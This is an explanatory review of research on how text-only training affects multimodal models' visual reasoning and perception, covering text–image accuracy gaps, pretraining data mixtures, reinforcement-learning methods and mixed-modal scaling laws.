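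Models may also reason worse about images because the format is unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone could shift accuracy by up to 38 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Yet when two of the models were asked only to copy the text in that font, they got just 1% to 6% of the words wrong, and they weren't clearly more likely to fail the problems they copied badly. An unusual font can apparently disrupt reasoning even when the model can read it, though misreading a single number could still lead to a wrong answer.

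Results on real documents, as opposed to artificially printed text, are mixed. Most models did worse on screenshots of Wikipedia than on plain text, but all five models in the comparison did better on images of research paper pages. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% on the text and 77.3% on the images. Models train on many such pages, so familiarity may help. But a page also has a layout that plain text lacks, and a gain of 25 points suggests that the two versions were not equivalent.

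These explanations are compatible. An unfamiliar image might produce vectors that activate reasoning only weakly, and a short answer might be one result.

Models trained to reason at length have smaller gaps between text and pictures. In TokenSwap, these models scored an average of 10.1 points lower with pictures than with text, while the others scored 25.5 points lower. The reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger in other ways, so a comparison within one family is more informative. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-4B scored 70.7% with text and 52.3% with pictures, while the reasoning version scored 88.9% and 78.0%. The reasoning version therefore improved more on pictures than on text, though its reasoning training probably included images. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not reliably narrow their gaps in TokenSwap, where the main difficulty is recognising pictures.

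### How far light training closes the gap

To teach models to reason from images as they do from text, Sun and colleagues had each model solve training problems as text. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer and trained the model to produce the same solutions from images of the problems. They froze the vision encoder and trained only a small set of added weights in the language backbone. Training on about 7,000 GSM8K problems took roughly two hours on one graphics processor. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B (in per cent):

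| Trained on | Tested on | Text, before → after | Image, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 93.6 → 94.1 | 30.7 → 92.7 |
| GSM8K | MMLU | 78.4 → 75.5 | 71.0 → 72.7 |
| MMLU | MMLU | 78.4 → 72.2 | 71.0 → 71.7 |

The gap almost disappeared on GSM8K. The training can't have taught the model much new mathematics, because it used the model's own solutions. When Sun and colleagues trained only the vision encoder instead, the image score still rose to 85.3%. Adjusting either part closed most of the gap, which suggests that the problem was more a poor match between the two parts than a missing ability in one of them.

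The result on MMLU is much less impressive. The gap between the text and image scores shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5 after training on MMLU, but mainly because the text score fell by 6.2 points. The image score rose by only 0.7.

Lau and colleagues' method, TIGER, concentrates on the problems that show the gap. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B mathematics problems both as text and as images and kept the 3,401 that it solved only as text. They then trained it on the image versions with reinforcement learning, using eight attempts per problem and a reward based mostly on correct answers. Its score on the images of MATH-500 rose from 70.9% to 82.4%, above its original text score of 75.5%.

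Most of that gain did not require training on images. When Lau and colleagues trained the model on the same problems as text, its image score still rose to 79.3%, and training on images added only the remaining 3.1 points. The final score also does not show that the gap closed, because it is compared with the text score from before training, which training probably raised too.

Training on images mattered more for MathVerse, a test of geometry problems with diagrams. The score rose from 54.5% to 57.5% after training on text and to 65.8% after training on images. The training images contained only printed words, so the model probably learned to make better use of information it could already extract from the diagrams. Some of the gain may also come from better reading of words in images, since some MathVerse problems include their wording in the image.

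The gap is harder to close when the model has to recognise pictures. Hua and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B extra training on about 117,000 examples, either as plain text or with pictures replacing some words. The TokenSwap gap was 23.2 points without this training, 26.8 with the text version and 16.7 with the picture version. Training with pictures helped, but more than half of the gap remained after far more examples than Qwen3-VL-8B needed on GSM8K.

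For printed problems, the gap between image and text is often easy to close, because the model can already reason and read the words, and a few thousand examples can teach it to do both together. If a language breakthrough made a model much better at reasoning, its developers could probably extend most of that improvement to images of printed text with little extra training.

The same training should not be expected to improve a model's vision. Sun and colleagues tested their trained models on a version of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, that puts each question and its picture in one image. No model's score changed significantly. TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on RoboSpatial-Home, which tests judgments about where things are in a home, only from 48.9% to 50.3%.

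## What does training on text alone do for vision?

Training a model on text alone can make it clearly better at reasoning about images. The effect on perception is harder to predict, since perception improved in some experiments and got worse in others. The gains on MATH-500 were measured on images of printed words, so a fairer test needs photographs, charts and diagrams.

### Choosing the text before the model sees an image

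In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han, Tong and colleagues at Meta and the University of Oxford studied how the text used in pretraining affects vision later. They pretrained language models from scratch on different kinds of text, then gave them all the same visual training. They ran more than 100 experiments, using 500,000 GPU-hours. The models had between 340 million and 13 billion parameters, and most experiments used 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of text.

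After pretraining, Han and colleagues connected each language model to a ready-made vision encoder. They trained the connecting network on a million captioned images, then fine-tuned the model on 3.5 million examples, about 2 million of which included an image. They used the same visual examples in the same order for every model, so differences in visual scores should come mainly from the pretraining text.

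The tests were 16 visual benchmarks in four groups. The "General" group has everyday questions about photographs, and a second group covers reading text and charts. The "Knowledge" group has science and mathematics problems with pictures, and the "Vision-Centric" group covers counting, depth, spatial relations and visual puzzles.

In one experiment, researchers trained 16 models, each on a single kind of text. The models that scored best on the Vision-Centric benchmarks, all above 42%, had been trained either on text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text full of descriptions of visible things, such as writing about art and food. It is more surprising that code would prepare a model for pictures than that descriptions of food would.

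To separate the effects of reasoning text and visual description, Han and colleagues had a language model label which parts of a pool of about 300 billion tokens contained reasoning about code, mathematics or science, and which described visible things. They varied the share of each kind while keeping the total at 30 billion tokens. Visual scores rose steadily as the share of reasoning text grew to 75%. A little visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping.

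Of the 30 text blends tested, one with 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description had the highest visual average, 32.7%. The worst blend scored 30.7%. Each blend had only one training run, so these results are only a rough guide to the best proportions.

Han and colleagues also looked for a practical recipe that would not damage language ability. These are three of the eleven mixtures they tried, each with 50 billion tokens:

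| | Best for language | Balanced | Best for vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 50% | 40% | 26% |
| Code | 20% | 35% | 41% |
| Mathematics | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Academic papers | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Literature | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Encyclopedias | 2.5% | 8% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy on language tests | 53.0% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Accuracy on visual tests | 32.4% | 33.3% | 33.4% |

The balanced mixture has twice as much mathematics and nearly twice as much code as the language mixture, but its visual accuracy is less than a point higher. The choice of text seems to matter only slightly for vision at this scale.

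### Does the text improve reasoning or perception?

Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from training on text, while perception depends more on the vision encoder and visual training. They treat the General and text-reading benchmarks as mostly testing perception, and the Knowledge and Vision-Centric ones as mostly testing reasoning.

Across 105 of the models, scores on the two groups of perception tests were moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.37), as were scores on the two groups of reasoning tests (0.33). Correlations between perception and reasoning scores were close to zero or slightly negative, so a model could be good at one kind of test without being good at the other. The models differ only in the amount and kind of text they were trained on, so general progress over time doesn't inflate these correlations as it does in comparisons of models from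 different years.

Changing the vision encoder gave a similar result. With each of three encoders, more reasoning text led to higher scores on the reasoning benchmarks, and the three curves had nearly the same shape. The curves for the perception benchmarks differed from encoder to encoder, so they showed no general benefit from reasoning text.

Han and colleagues also removed parts of the visual fine-tuning data. Removing the perception examples lowered scores most on the perception benchmarks, while removing the reasoning examples caused only small or modest losses on any benchmark. This fits the idea that the model had already learned to reason from text. But the full collection contained 1.8 million perception examples and 0.6 million reasoning examples, so removing all the perception examples cut three times as much data.

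The Vision-Centric group includes counting objects and judging depth, which most people would call perception, so reading code before the visual training may have improved perception after all. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. Some of the improvement could also come from better guessing, since they found that models can "hack" visual tasks using language.

Their largest experiment fits the conclusion less well than the small ones. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with the language mixture and one with the balanced mixture, and gave both a larger set of visual examples:

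| Benchmarks | Language mixture | Balanced mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9% | 49.6% | +2.7 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.5% | 23.6% | +2.1 |
| Knowledge | 28.4% | 29.0% | +0.7 |
| Vision-Centric | 46.3% | 46.6% | +0.3 |
| All 16 | 37.3% | 38.6% | +1.3 |

Nearly all the gain was on the benchmarks that Han and colleagues associate with perception, although the last two groups should have gained most if reasoning text mainly builds visual reasoning. The balanced model had also become the better language model after about 600 billion tokens, so general quality may explain its visual lead better than any particular skill does. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to conclude more.

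The models' written explanations give some direct evidence that reasoning carries over to vision. Han and colleagues asked models to explain their answers to visual questions, and another language model judged whether the explanations were logically sound. As the share of code-reasoning text in pretraining rose from 0% to 100%, the share of sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and their average length rose from about 8 to 53. The increase in soundness is encouraging, but over 90% of the explanations were still unsound. The extra length may partly be a style learned from code, as Han and colleagues suggest.

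It is less clear where any perception these models gain from text comes from. Ordinary web pages were the best single source for the General and text-reading benchmarks, and none of the more specialised sources helped consistently. To test perception more directly, Han and colleagues wrote four-option questions about whether something appears in a picture, using 1,861 images. The model trained on web pages again did best, and its lead was clearest on objects that filled less than 60% of the picture. Han and colleagues suggest that varied text mentions many small, easily overlooked things, so a model trained on it is better prepared to recognise them.

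### The Platonic representation hypothesis

One possible explanation for why training on text would help a model with vision is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as models grow and train on more varied data, their internal representations become more alike, whether they train on text or images. On this view, a sentence and a photograph are two projections of the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave, so a model that learns enough from one kind of projection will recover some of the structure behind both.

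Testing this requires comparing vectors from two unrelated models. Comparing them number by number doesn't work, because the fifth number in a language model's vector has nothing to do with the fifth number in an image model's. Han and colleagues therefore follow Huh's group and compare which items have similar vectors within each model.

They start with pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. The image model turns every picture into a vector, and the language model does the same with every caption. For each picture, they find the 20 other pictures whose vectors have the largest inner product with its own. They then find the 20 nearest captions to that picture's caption. If $V_i$ and $L_i$ are the two sets of neighbours for item $i$, the alignment over $n$ items is

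$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V_i \cap L_i|}{20}.$$

Suppose the first item is a lighthouse. If five items are among both the 20 pictures nearest its picture and the 20 captions nearest its caption, the lighthouse contributes 5/20, or 0.25. Two models that agreed on every item's neighbours would score 1, while two unrelated models would score about 0.02 with 1,000 items, because they would share about 2% of their neighbours by chance.

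Han and colleagues averaged this score over three image models. Alignment generally rose with the share of reasoning text, peaked at 75% and fell at 100%. They hypothesize that code and mathematics, like visual scenes, have parts nested inside larger parts, but that a model trained only on them lacks the words to connect that structure to visible things. The data support this only weakly because the rise was uneven.

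A language model could get a high score without being ready to see. The nearest neighbours of a beach photograph are probably other beach photographs, and those of its caption are probably other captions that mention beaches. The two sets of neighbours could match completely even if no caption mentioned where anything was. The score therefore tests agreement about a picture's subject, while the failures on HSS and BabyVision mostly concern finer details.

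One of the three image models is a version of CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. Some of its agreement with language models comes from that training and can't count as evidence that separate models converge on their own.

Two models can group things the same way and still use completely different vectors, so a multimodal model would still need a connecting network. If the hypothesis is right, the model would still need image data, but the connecting network should be easier to train. That would help explain why a million captioned images were enough to connect Han's models to an encoder, and why blocks from language models can improve image networks.

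### Further text training for a model that can already see

A language breakthrough is more likely to come from better post-training than from a new pretraining mix of web pages and code. The closest comparison is therefore a finished multimodal model that is trained further on text-only reasoning.

In *VOLD*, Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small multimodal model, on text alone and kept its vision encoder frozen. They first trained it to imitate solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems written by a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, which is larger and handles only text.

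In the next stage, the student wrote its own solutions to mathematics problems and received a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When it was wrong, the training also pulled it towards the probabilities that the teacher would have given to each next token. For each solution, the quantity to be minimised was roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,(1-r)\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big).$$

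The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, given the text $h_t$ so far, and $\beta$ sets the weight on that distance. The factor $(1-r)$ removes the teacher's influence after a correct answer, so the student can keep a method that works even if the teacher would have used another.

The visual results show an exchange of perception for reasoning. The table also includes VLAA-Thinker, which other researchers made from the same starting model with reinforcement learning on images:

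| Test | Before | VOLD (text only) | VLAA-Thinker (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, reasoning | 53.5% | 55.9% | 58.6% |
| MMStar, perception | 58.4% | 54.4% | 53.2% |
| MME, reasoning (points) | 594 | 738 | 634 |
| MME, perception (points) | 1,564 | 1,530 | 1,552 |
| MathVerse | 31.2% | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 27.1% | 32.0% | 24.6% |

MMStar and MME are general visual tests, MathVerse covers mathematics with diagrams, and MMMU-Pro contains college-level questions. The overall MMStar score fell only from 55.9% to 55.2%, so it doesn't reveal either change on its own.

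VLAA-Thinker also got worse at perception, even though it trained on images. Bousselham and colleagues conclude that reasoning-focused training in general causes the decline, not the absence of images. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule, but they make it less likely that the text-only data was the cause.

Text training does not always improve vision. After the first stage alone, VOLD's student scored lower than before on all eight visual benchmarks. Its score on LogicVista, a test of visual logic puzzles, fell from 40.3% to 28.9%, then rose to 45.0% after the second stage. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that they had not filtered out of the teacher's output.

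They also varied the size of the teacher, which bears on whether better language models produce better vision. Increasing the teacher from 4 billion parameters to 8 billion raised the student's scores on most benchmarks, but increasing it to 14 billion brought no consistent gain. The student has only 3 billion parameters and probably couldn't learn more from the largest teacher, so a laboratory would need a larger student to benefit from a much stronger teacher.

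The gains can carry over between human languages as well as from text to images. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on 260,000 Korean-language problems. The reasoning in the worked solutions was mostly in English, with key terms and quotations kept in Korean. One of the nine, Google's Gemma 3 12B, also accepts images, so the team could test its vision. Gemma's score on text-only Korean competition mathematics rose from 28.1% to 46.1%.

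Without any image training, this model also did notably better on two Korean visual tests, one of science and mathematics problems and one of commonsense reasoning. On K-Viscuit, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge about pictures, it improved little or not at all. Son and colleagues call the benefit selective. But K-Viscuit is a poor measure of perception, because a model may perceive a dish accurately without knowing its name.

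### How much of a text gain reaches a diagram

The geometry benchmark from Chung and colleagues gives every problem both as a diagram and as a complete written description, so it can be used to estimate how much of a gain carries over from text to diagrams. They tested two models, Revisual-R1 and OVR, which other teams had made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by first fine-tuning it on text. They had both the original human-made diagrams and new ones they drew from each problem's formal specification.

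| Problem given as | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Revisual-R1 after text training | OVR after text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 38.9% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| Original diagram | 34.7% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| New diagram | 33.2% | 39.2% | 38.7% |

Both models improved much more on the written problems than on the new diagrams, where they gained 6.0 and 5.5 points, about a quarter and a fifth of their gains on text. The gap between their scores on the two grew from under 6 points to 23 and 27.5. A large improvement in language reasoning can therefore raise visual scores while widening the gap between text and vision.

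About two-fifths of the gain carried over on the original diagrams. Chung and colleagues suspect that models benefit from having seen similar figures in training, since the original diagrams come from existing sources. If so, a benchmark built from textbook figures will overstate transfer to unfamiliar images.

Later reinforcement learning that included images moved OVR's scores in the other direction, raising them by 4.2 points on written problems and 5.0 points on new diagrams. The gain was slightly larger on diagrams, although the model had already learned most of its reasoning from text.

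Teaching a model each skill separately may not be enough, either. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems on which models failed at both perception and reasoning, but on many of those problems, the models then had both skills and still failed to combine them. Chung and colleagues compare this to a known weakness in language models, which sometimes answer every part of a question correctly but not the question as a whole.

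### Why perception sometimes improves and sometimes gets worse

Chung and colleagues also tested perception directly by asking about single facts in the diagrams. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. Text training, which contained no images, improved some of these scores considerably:

| Fact to read from the diagram | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Revisual-R1 after text training | OVR after text training |
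|---|---|---|---|
| Which angle has a given size | 68.1% | 82.3% | 86.0% |
| Which lines are parallel | 49.0% | 65.4% | 79.8% |
| Which points form a triangle | 69.1% | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| Which points lie on one line | 59.5% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| Which lines have equal length | 57.4% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Which line has a given length | 86.6% | 81.7% | 83.2% |

This seems to contradict VOLD, where perception got worse. Rechecking the image may explain part of the difference. In one diagram, 25° is written at a point V, and the label could belong to angle YVW or ZVY. The original model chose ZVY. Revisual-R1 switched between the two, then wrote that the diagram showed no line from V to Z, so ZVY could not be an angle, and chose YVW. The visual tokens stay in the model's input while it writes, so it can use them again when it rechecks an answer.

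To see how common this was, Chung and colleagues counted phrases like "Wait" in the models' answers. These phrases were more frequent in answers that training had turned from wrong to right than in answers that were right all along. However, the first group probably contains harder questions, which may prompt more hesitation. Comparing these answers with those that stayed wrong would help separate the two explanations.

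A model can also work out some of these facts without seeing them well. In one answer that Chung and colleagues reproduce, the model picks three points as collinear because the arrangement "aligns with typical geometric setups". Better knowledge of geometry makes such guesses more accurate, but it would help much less in judging the colour of a car in a photograph or which of two lines is longer. This fits the uneven results in the table, where scores improved for angles and shapes but not for lengths.

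The results on perception look less contradictory once the type of test is taken into account:

| Experiment | Training | Test of perception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | More reasoning text in pretraining | General questions, text and charts | No consistent trend |
| Bousselham and colleagues | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on text | Perception questions in MMStar | Down 4.0 points |
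| Chung and colleagues | Fine-tuning on text | Angles and shapes in diagrams | Mostly up |
| Chung and colleagues | Fine-tuning on text | Lengths in diagrams | Unchanged or down |

Text training appears to help when a model can check its first impression by reasoning, and otherwise to have little effect or do some harm. This is an interpretation, since nobody has run all four tests on one model. The models also differ in size and training data, which Chung and colleagues list as a limitation of their own comparisons.

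VOLD's encoder was frozen, so it produced the same output for every image as before, and the loss must have come from the student becoming worse at using that output. Perhaps after training on thousands of long text solutions, the student relies less on the image, or abandons a correct first reading of it while reasoning. Either problem should be easier to fix than missing visual information, because the encoder still provides that information.

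### Is reinforcement learning held back by perception or by reasoning?

Even when models train on images, reinforcement learning tends to improve reasoning more than perception. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained a model with a standard method and sorted its mistakes on WeMath, a set of math problems with pictures, into reasoning and perception errors. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but perception errors barely changed.

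The way the method assigns credit helps explain this. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. The training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of five attempts are right, the mean score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right attempt gets a signal of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Every step of an attempt gets the same signal. Training therefore discourages a correct reading of a diagram when an arithmetic mistake makes the answer wrong, and encourages a misreading when the model reaches the right answer by luck.

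Zhang and colleagues added a separate reward for perception. Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote a short checklist of factual questions about each image, such as how many items it shows. If the model got the whole checklist wrong in all its attempts, the training skipped the main problem. Otherwise, the higher the checklist score, the more weight the training gave to reasoning, up to a limit. This reduced both perception and reasoning errors. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 40.1% to 44.2% with the standard method and to 47.9% with the checklist.

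Chung and colleagues concluded instead that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception, but again the measurements differ. They asked about one fact at a time, whereas Zhang's team looked for misreadings in full solutions. A model could get better at answering isolated questions and still misread the same diagrams while solving a problem.

In October 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tried to measure which of the two abilities limits a given model on a given benchmark. They collect the questions that the model gets wrong and give it help of two different kinds:

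- To test perception, a stronger model describes the image in detail without seeing the question. The original model then tries again with this description.
- To test reasoning, the original model describes the image, again without seeing the question. The stronger model then tries to answer from that description alone.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong. Better descriptions fix 40 of them, and a better reasoner fixes 30, including 15 that better descriptions also fix. The model's room for improvement is then 40% through perception and 30% through reasoning. In total, 55 questions can be fixed by at least one of the two, and the better reasoner fixes 30 of those, or about 55%.

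The method depends on written descriptions preserving what a model sees. Yang and colleagues compared the models' answers from the image with their answers from their own descriptions of it. Average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower with the descriptions, depending on the model. This suggests that the descriptions preserve most of what these benchmarks require, though an exact curve or a tangle of lines would be harder to describe.

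They applied the method to four models and 17 benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the stronger models. Whether perception or reasoning was the bigger limit often depended on the model as much as on the benchmark. On MME, two Qwen models would have gained more from better reasoning, while Gemma 3 27B would have gained much more from better perception. On MathVista, which is meant to test mathematical reasoning, better perception corrected more mistakes than better reasoning did for all four models.

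That last comparison probably favours perception somewhat. A mistake counts as fixed by better perception if the model succeeds with a description from either of the two stronger models, with or without the original image, which gives it four chances. Better reasoning gets only two chances, and the stronger model must also be able to answer from the image itself. This bias affects every benchmark, so it should matter less when Yang and colleagues compare benchmarks with one another.

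Across the benchmarks, reinforcement learning helped less where perception left more room for improvement, and more where reasoning accounted for a larger share of the rescued mistakes. The pattern held for two training methods and more than one size of model. Some of the scores (in per cent) show it clearly. GRAD, in the table, is a new method that Yang and colleagues propose:

| Model | Test | Before | Standard reinforcement learning | GRAD |
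|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MATH-Vision (mathematics) | 13.5 | 18.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | PerceptionBench | 22.7 | 21.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MATH-Vision (mathematics) | 30.3 | 37.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | PerceptionBench | 24.8 | 25.7 | 27.9 |

GRAD is meant to train perception directly. The model attempts a question several times, and GRAD records how much attention it gave each part of the image in the most successful attempt. GRAD then trains the model to bring its attention in the less successful attempts closer to that pattern. When Yang and colleagues used the pattern from a randomly chosen attempt instead, the average score over seven benchmarks fell below that of standard reinforcement learning, so the benefit does seem to come from attending to the right parts of the image.

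The GRAD paper argues that rewards for correct perception work less well because they influence attention only indirectly, but its own results are mixed. The larger model scored 29.1% on PerceptionBench with Vision-SR1, which uses such a reward. That was higher than with GRAD, although GRAD had the better overall average.

All of this training used images, so it doesn't test what text alone can do. But the results suggest that a better method of teaching models to reason would help most on visual tasks where their perception is already good enough. The larger model's score in visual mathematics rose by up to ten points, but its score on PerceptionBench stayed below 30% with every method.

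## Does training on text and images together help both?

Training one model on both text and images usually helps it understand images and does little harm to its text ability, as long as the developer doesn't cut either kind of data to make room for the other. But a developer with a fixed budget has to make that cut, because training on images takes time that could have gone to text. The two kinds of data also share the model's parameters.

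*Towards a Unified Foundation Model* (2021) describes an early example of the conflict, in a transformer trained on images and unrelated text with different weights on the two tasks. As the weight on images rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's accuracy at filling in missing words fell from 64.4% to 46.2%, while its accuracy at classifying images rose only from 71.1% to 73.6%. Nearly all of the image gain came by a weight of 0.2, when text accuracy was still 63.6%, so raising the weight further greatly reduced text accuracy and barely improved image accuracy.

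### A law for competition and mutual help

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech and images. They turned everything into tokens so that one model could learn to predict all of it. They measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts data. For a single kind of data $j$, they modelled it as

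$$L_j = E_j + A_j N^{-\alpha_j} + B_j D_j^{-\beta_j}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D_j$ the number of training tokens. $E_j$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term comes from the model's limited size and the third from its limited training. The other constants are fitted to the experiments.

The fitted $\alpha$ is 0.18 for text and 0.13 for images. Halving the second term takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many parameters, or about 47 times as many for text and 200 for images.

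For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, $i$ and $j$, the law becomes

$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + A_{ij} N^{-\alpha_{ij}} + B_{ij} (D_i + D_j)^{-\beta_{ij}}.$$

The first part is the average loss of two separate models with $N$ parameters each. The remaining three terms describe the interaction. $C_{ij}$ is the most that combining the two kinds of data can reduce the loss, and the last two terms are the loss added by sharing a finite model and finite training. If the three terms add up to more than zero, the shared model does worse than the separate ones, which Aghajanyan's team calls competition. It does better if the sum is negative, even though it has half their combined parameters.

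For speech and text, the fitted values predict that the cheapest model to reach the break-even point has 28.35 billion parameters and trains on 45.12 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the cost is

$$6 \times (28.35 \times 10^9) \times (45.12 \times 10^9) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations.}$$

To test this, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a slightly larger model, with 30 billion parameters, on about 50 billion tokens, and it passed the break-even point.

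That result supports the law, but it is a single test, on speech instead of images. The formula also makes mutual help almost inevitable at some scale. Its penalties shrink as models and datasets grow while $C_{ij}$ stays the same, so any pair with a positive $C_{ij}$ must eventually do as well trained together as separately.

Competition between modalities also appeared during training. In one run on speech and text, a 2.7-billion-parameter model made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps. Such pauses were less common in larger models.

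### Does text help with understanding images or with generating them?

More recent experiments suggest that the answer depends on what the model must do with images. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models that read both text and images but write only text, so the loss measures how well they predict words, including those in captions. With ten times the computation, the loss fell by about 13% on captions and 9% on plain text. Overall, it fell at almost the same rate as GPT-3's, so adding images did not noticeably slow progress.

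Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained models that also generate images and sound. From 268 runs, they estimated how much each kind of data helps or hinders the others. If text makes up a share $h$ of the training tokens, then $D$ image tokens are worth

$$D_{\text{effective}} = D \cdot e^{v h}$$

image tokens, where a positive $v$ means that text helps. For images as a whole, $v$ was −0.583, so text got in the way. But when they split the visual loss in two, $v$ was +0.400 for predicting captions from images and −0.716 for generating images from captions.

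Suppose a model trains on a mix that is 90% text and includes 100 billion image tokens. Those image tokens count as about 143 billion for understanding images ($e^{0.36} \approx 1.43$) but only about 53 billion for generating images. For language, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 50 billion of the text tokens, or 5%.

These estimates are weakly supported. When Khandelwal and colleagues removed all such transfer from their law, its average error hardly changed, though its worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. When they fitted the law only to their two smallest models, the estimated harm to text from training on images almost disappeared. The positive effect on understanding is still plausible, since Han's team also found that the choice of pretraining text affects visual scores.

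### What happens when everything starts from scratch

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models without starting from an existing language model, so any language ability had to come from the study's own training. The models learn to predict the next token of text and to generate images by diffusion, which turns noise into a picture step by step. Vision, however, had a head start, because a pretrained, frozen encoder converted the images into vectors.

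Tong's team mainly compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models that also trained on about 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding video without captions did not make the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, and may have made it slightly better. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse. The team suspects the captions are responsible because they differ from ordinary text. The video result suggests that the images themselves are not the problem. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* reports that language ability collapses when captions make up nearly all of the data.

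Training on text also helped vision. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and 80 billion tokens of plain text answered visual questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions alone. Replacing the plain text with video or captioned images also helped, so the benefit may come from varied data more than from language in particular.

Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved image generation too, whereas Khandelwal's team found that text hindered it. Unlike the first team's models, Khandelwal's predict an image one token at a time, as if it were text, which may compete more directly with language. Nobody has tested that explanation by changing only the generation method.

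### How much more data vision needs

To find the best balance between model size and data, Tong and colleagues trained models of different sizes with the same amount of computation, $C$, and repeated this for several amounts. For text, the best number of parameters grew as $C^{0.47}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.53}$. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. Dividing each data exponent by the matching size exponent gives the data needed for a model with $N$ parameters:

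$$D_{\text{text}} \propto N^{0.53/0.47} \approx N^{1.13}, \qquad D_{\text{image}} \propto N^{0.63/0.37} \approx N^{1.70}.$$

The ratio of image data to text data that a model needs therefore grows as about $N^{0.57}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. If a model with one billion parameters needed equal amounts of both, a model with 100 billion would need about 14 times as much image data as text, and a model with a trillion would need about 51 times as much. A developer of a very large model would have to train it on far more image data than text or accept that vision is undertrained.

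The figure of 51 is very sensitive to the exponents. If the image exponents were 0.40 and 0.60, it would be 13. Other teams didn't find the same difference between text and images at all:

| Experiment | What the model learns to produce | Data exponent for text | Data exponent for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | Text only | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tong and colleagues, standard network | Text, and images by diffusion | 0.53 | 0.63 |
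| Tong and colleagues, with experts | Text, and images by diffusion | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, with experts | Text, images and sound as tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Vision's greater need for data may therefore be specific to generating images by diffusion. A developer who only wants a model to answer questions about pictures might not face it. There is a hint of this need in Shukor's results, though, where the best balance shifted towards more data and smaller models when captioned images made up more of the mixture.

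Repeating the same images is a poor substitute for new ones. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass is worth 63% as much as new data, a third pass 23%, and a fifth 3%.

### Do separate parameters ease the conflict?

If text and images compete for parameters, one remedy is to give each its own. A mixture of experts is one way to do this. Parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router trained with the rest of the model sends each token to a few of them. Text and images can then use different experts, and the model can have many more parameters without using more computation per token.

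In Tong's experiments, experts halved the difference between the data exponents for text and images, from 0.10 to 0.05. By the calculation above, the new exponents mean that a model with a trillion active parameters would need a ratio of image data to text data about 10 times that of a one-billion-parameter model, instead of 51 times. But the difference shrank because text needed more data. The exponent for images rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64, so experts did not reduce the amount of visual data required.

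Experts also improved the models' text predictions, but much of that improvement had nothing to do with the conflict. These are the perplexities, a measure of prediction error on text for which lower is better, after training with $10^{21}$ operations:

| | Text-only model | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| With experts | 12.0 | 12.3 |

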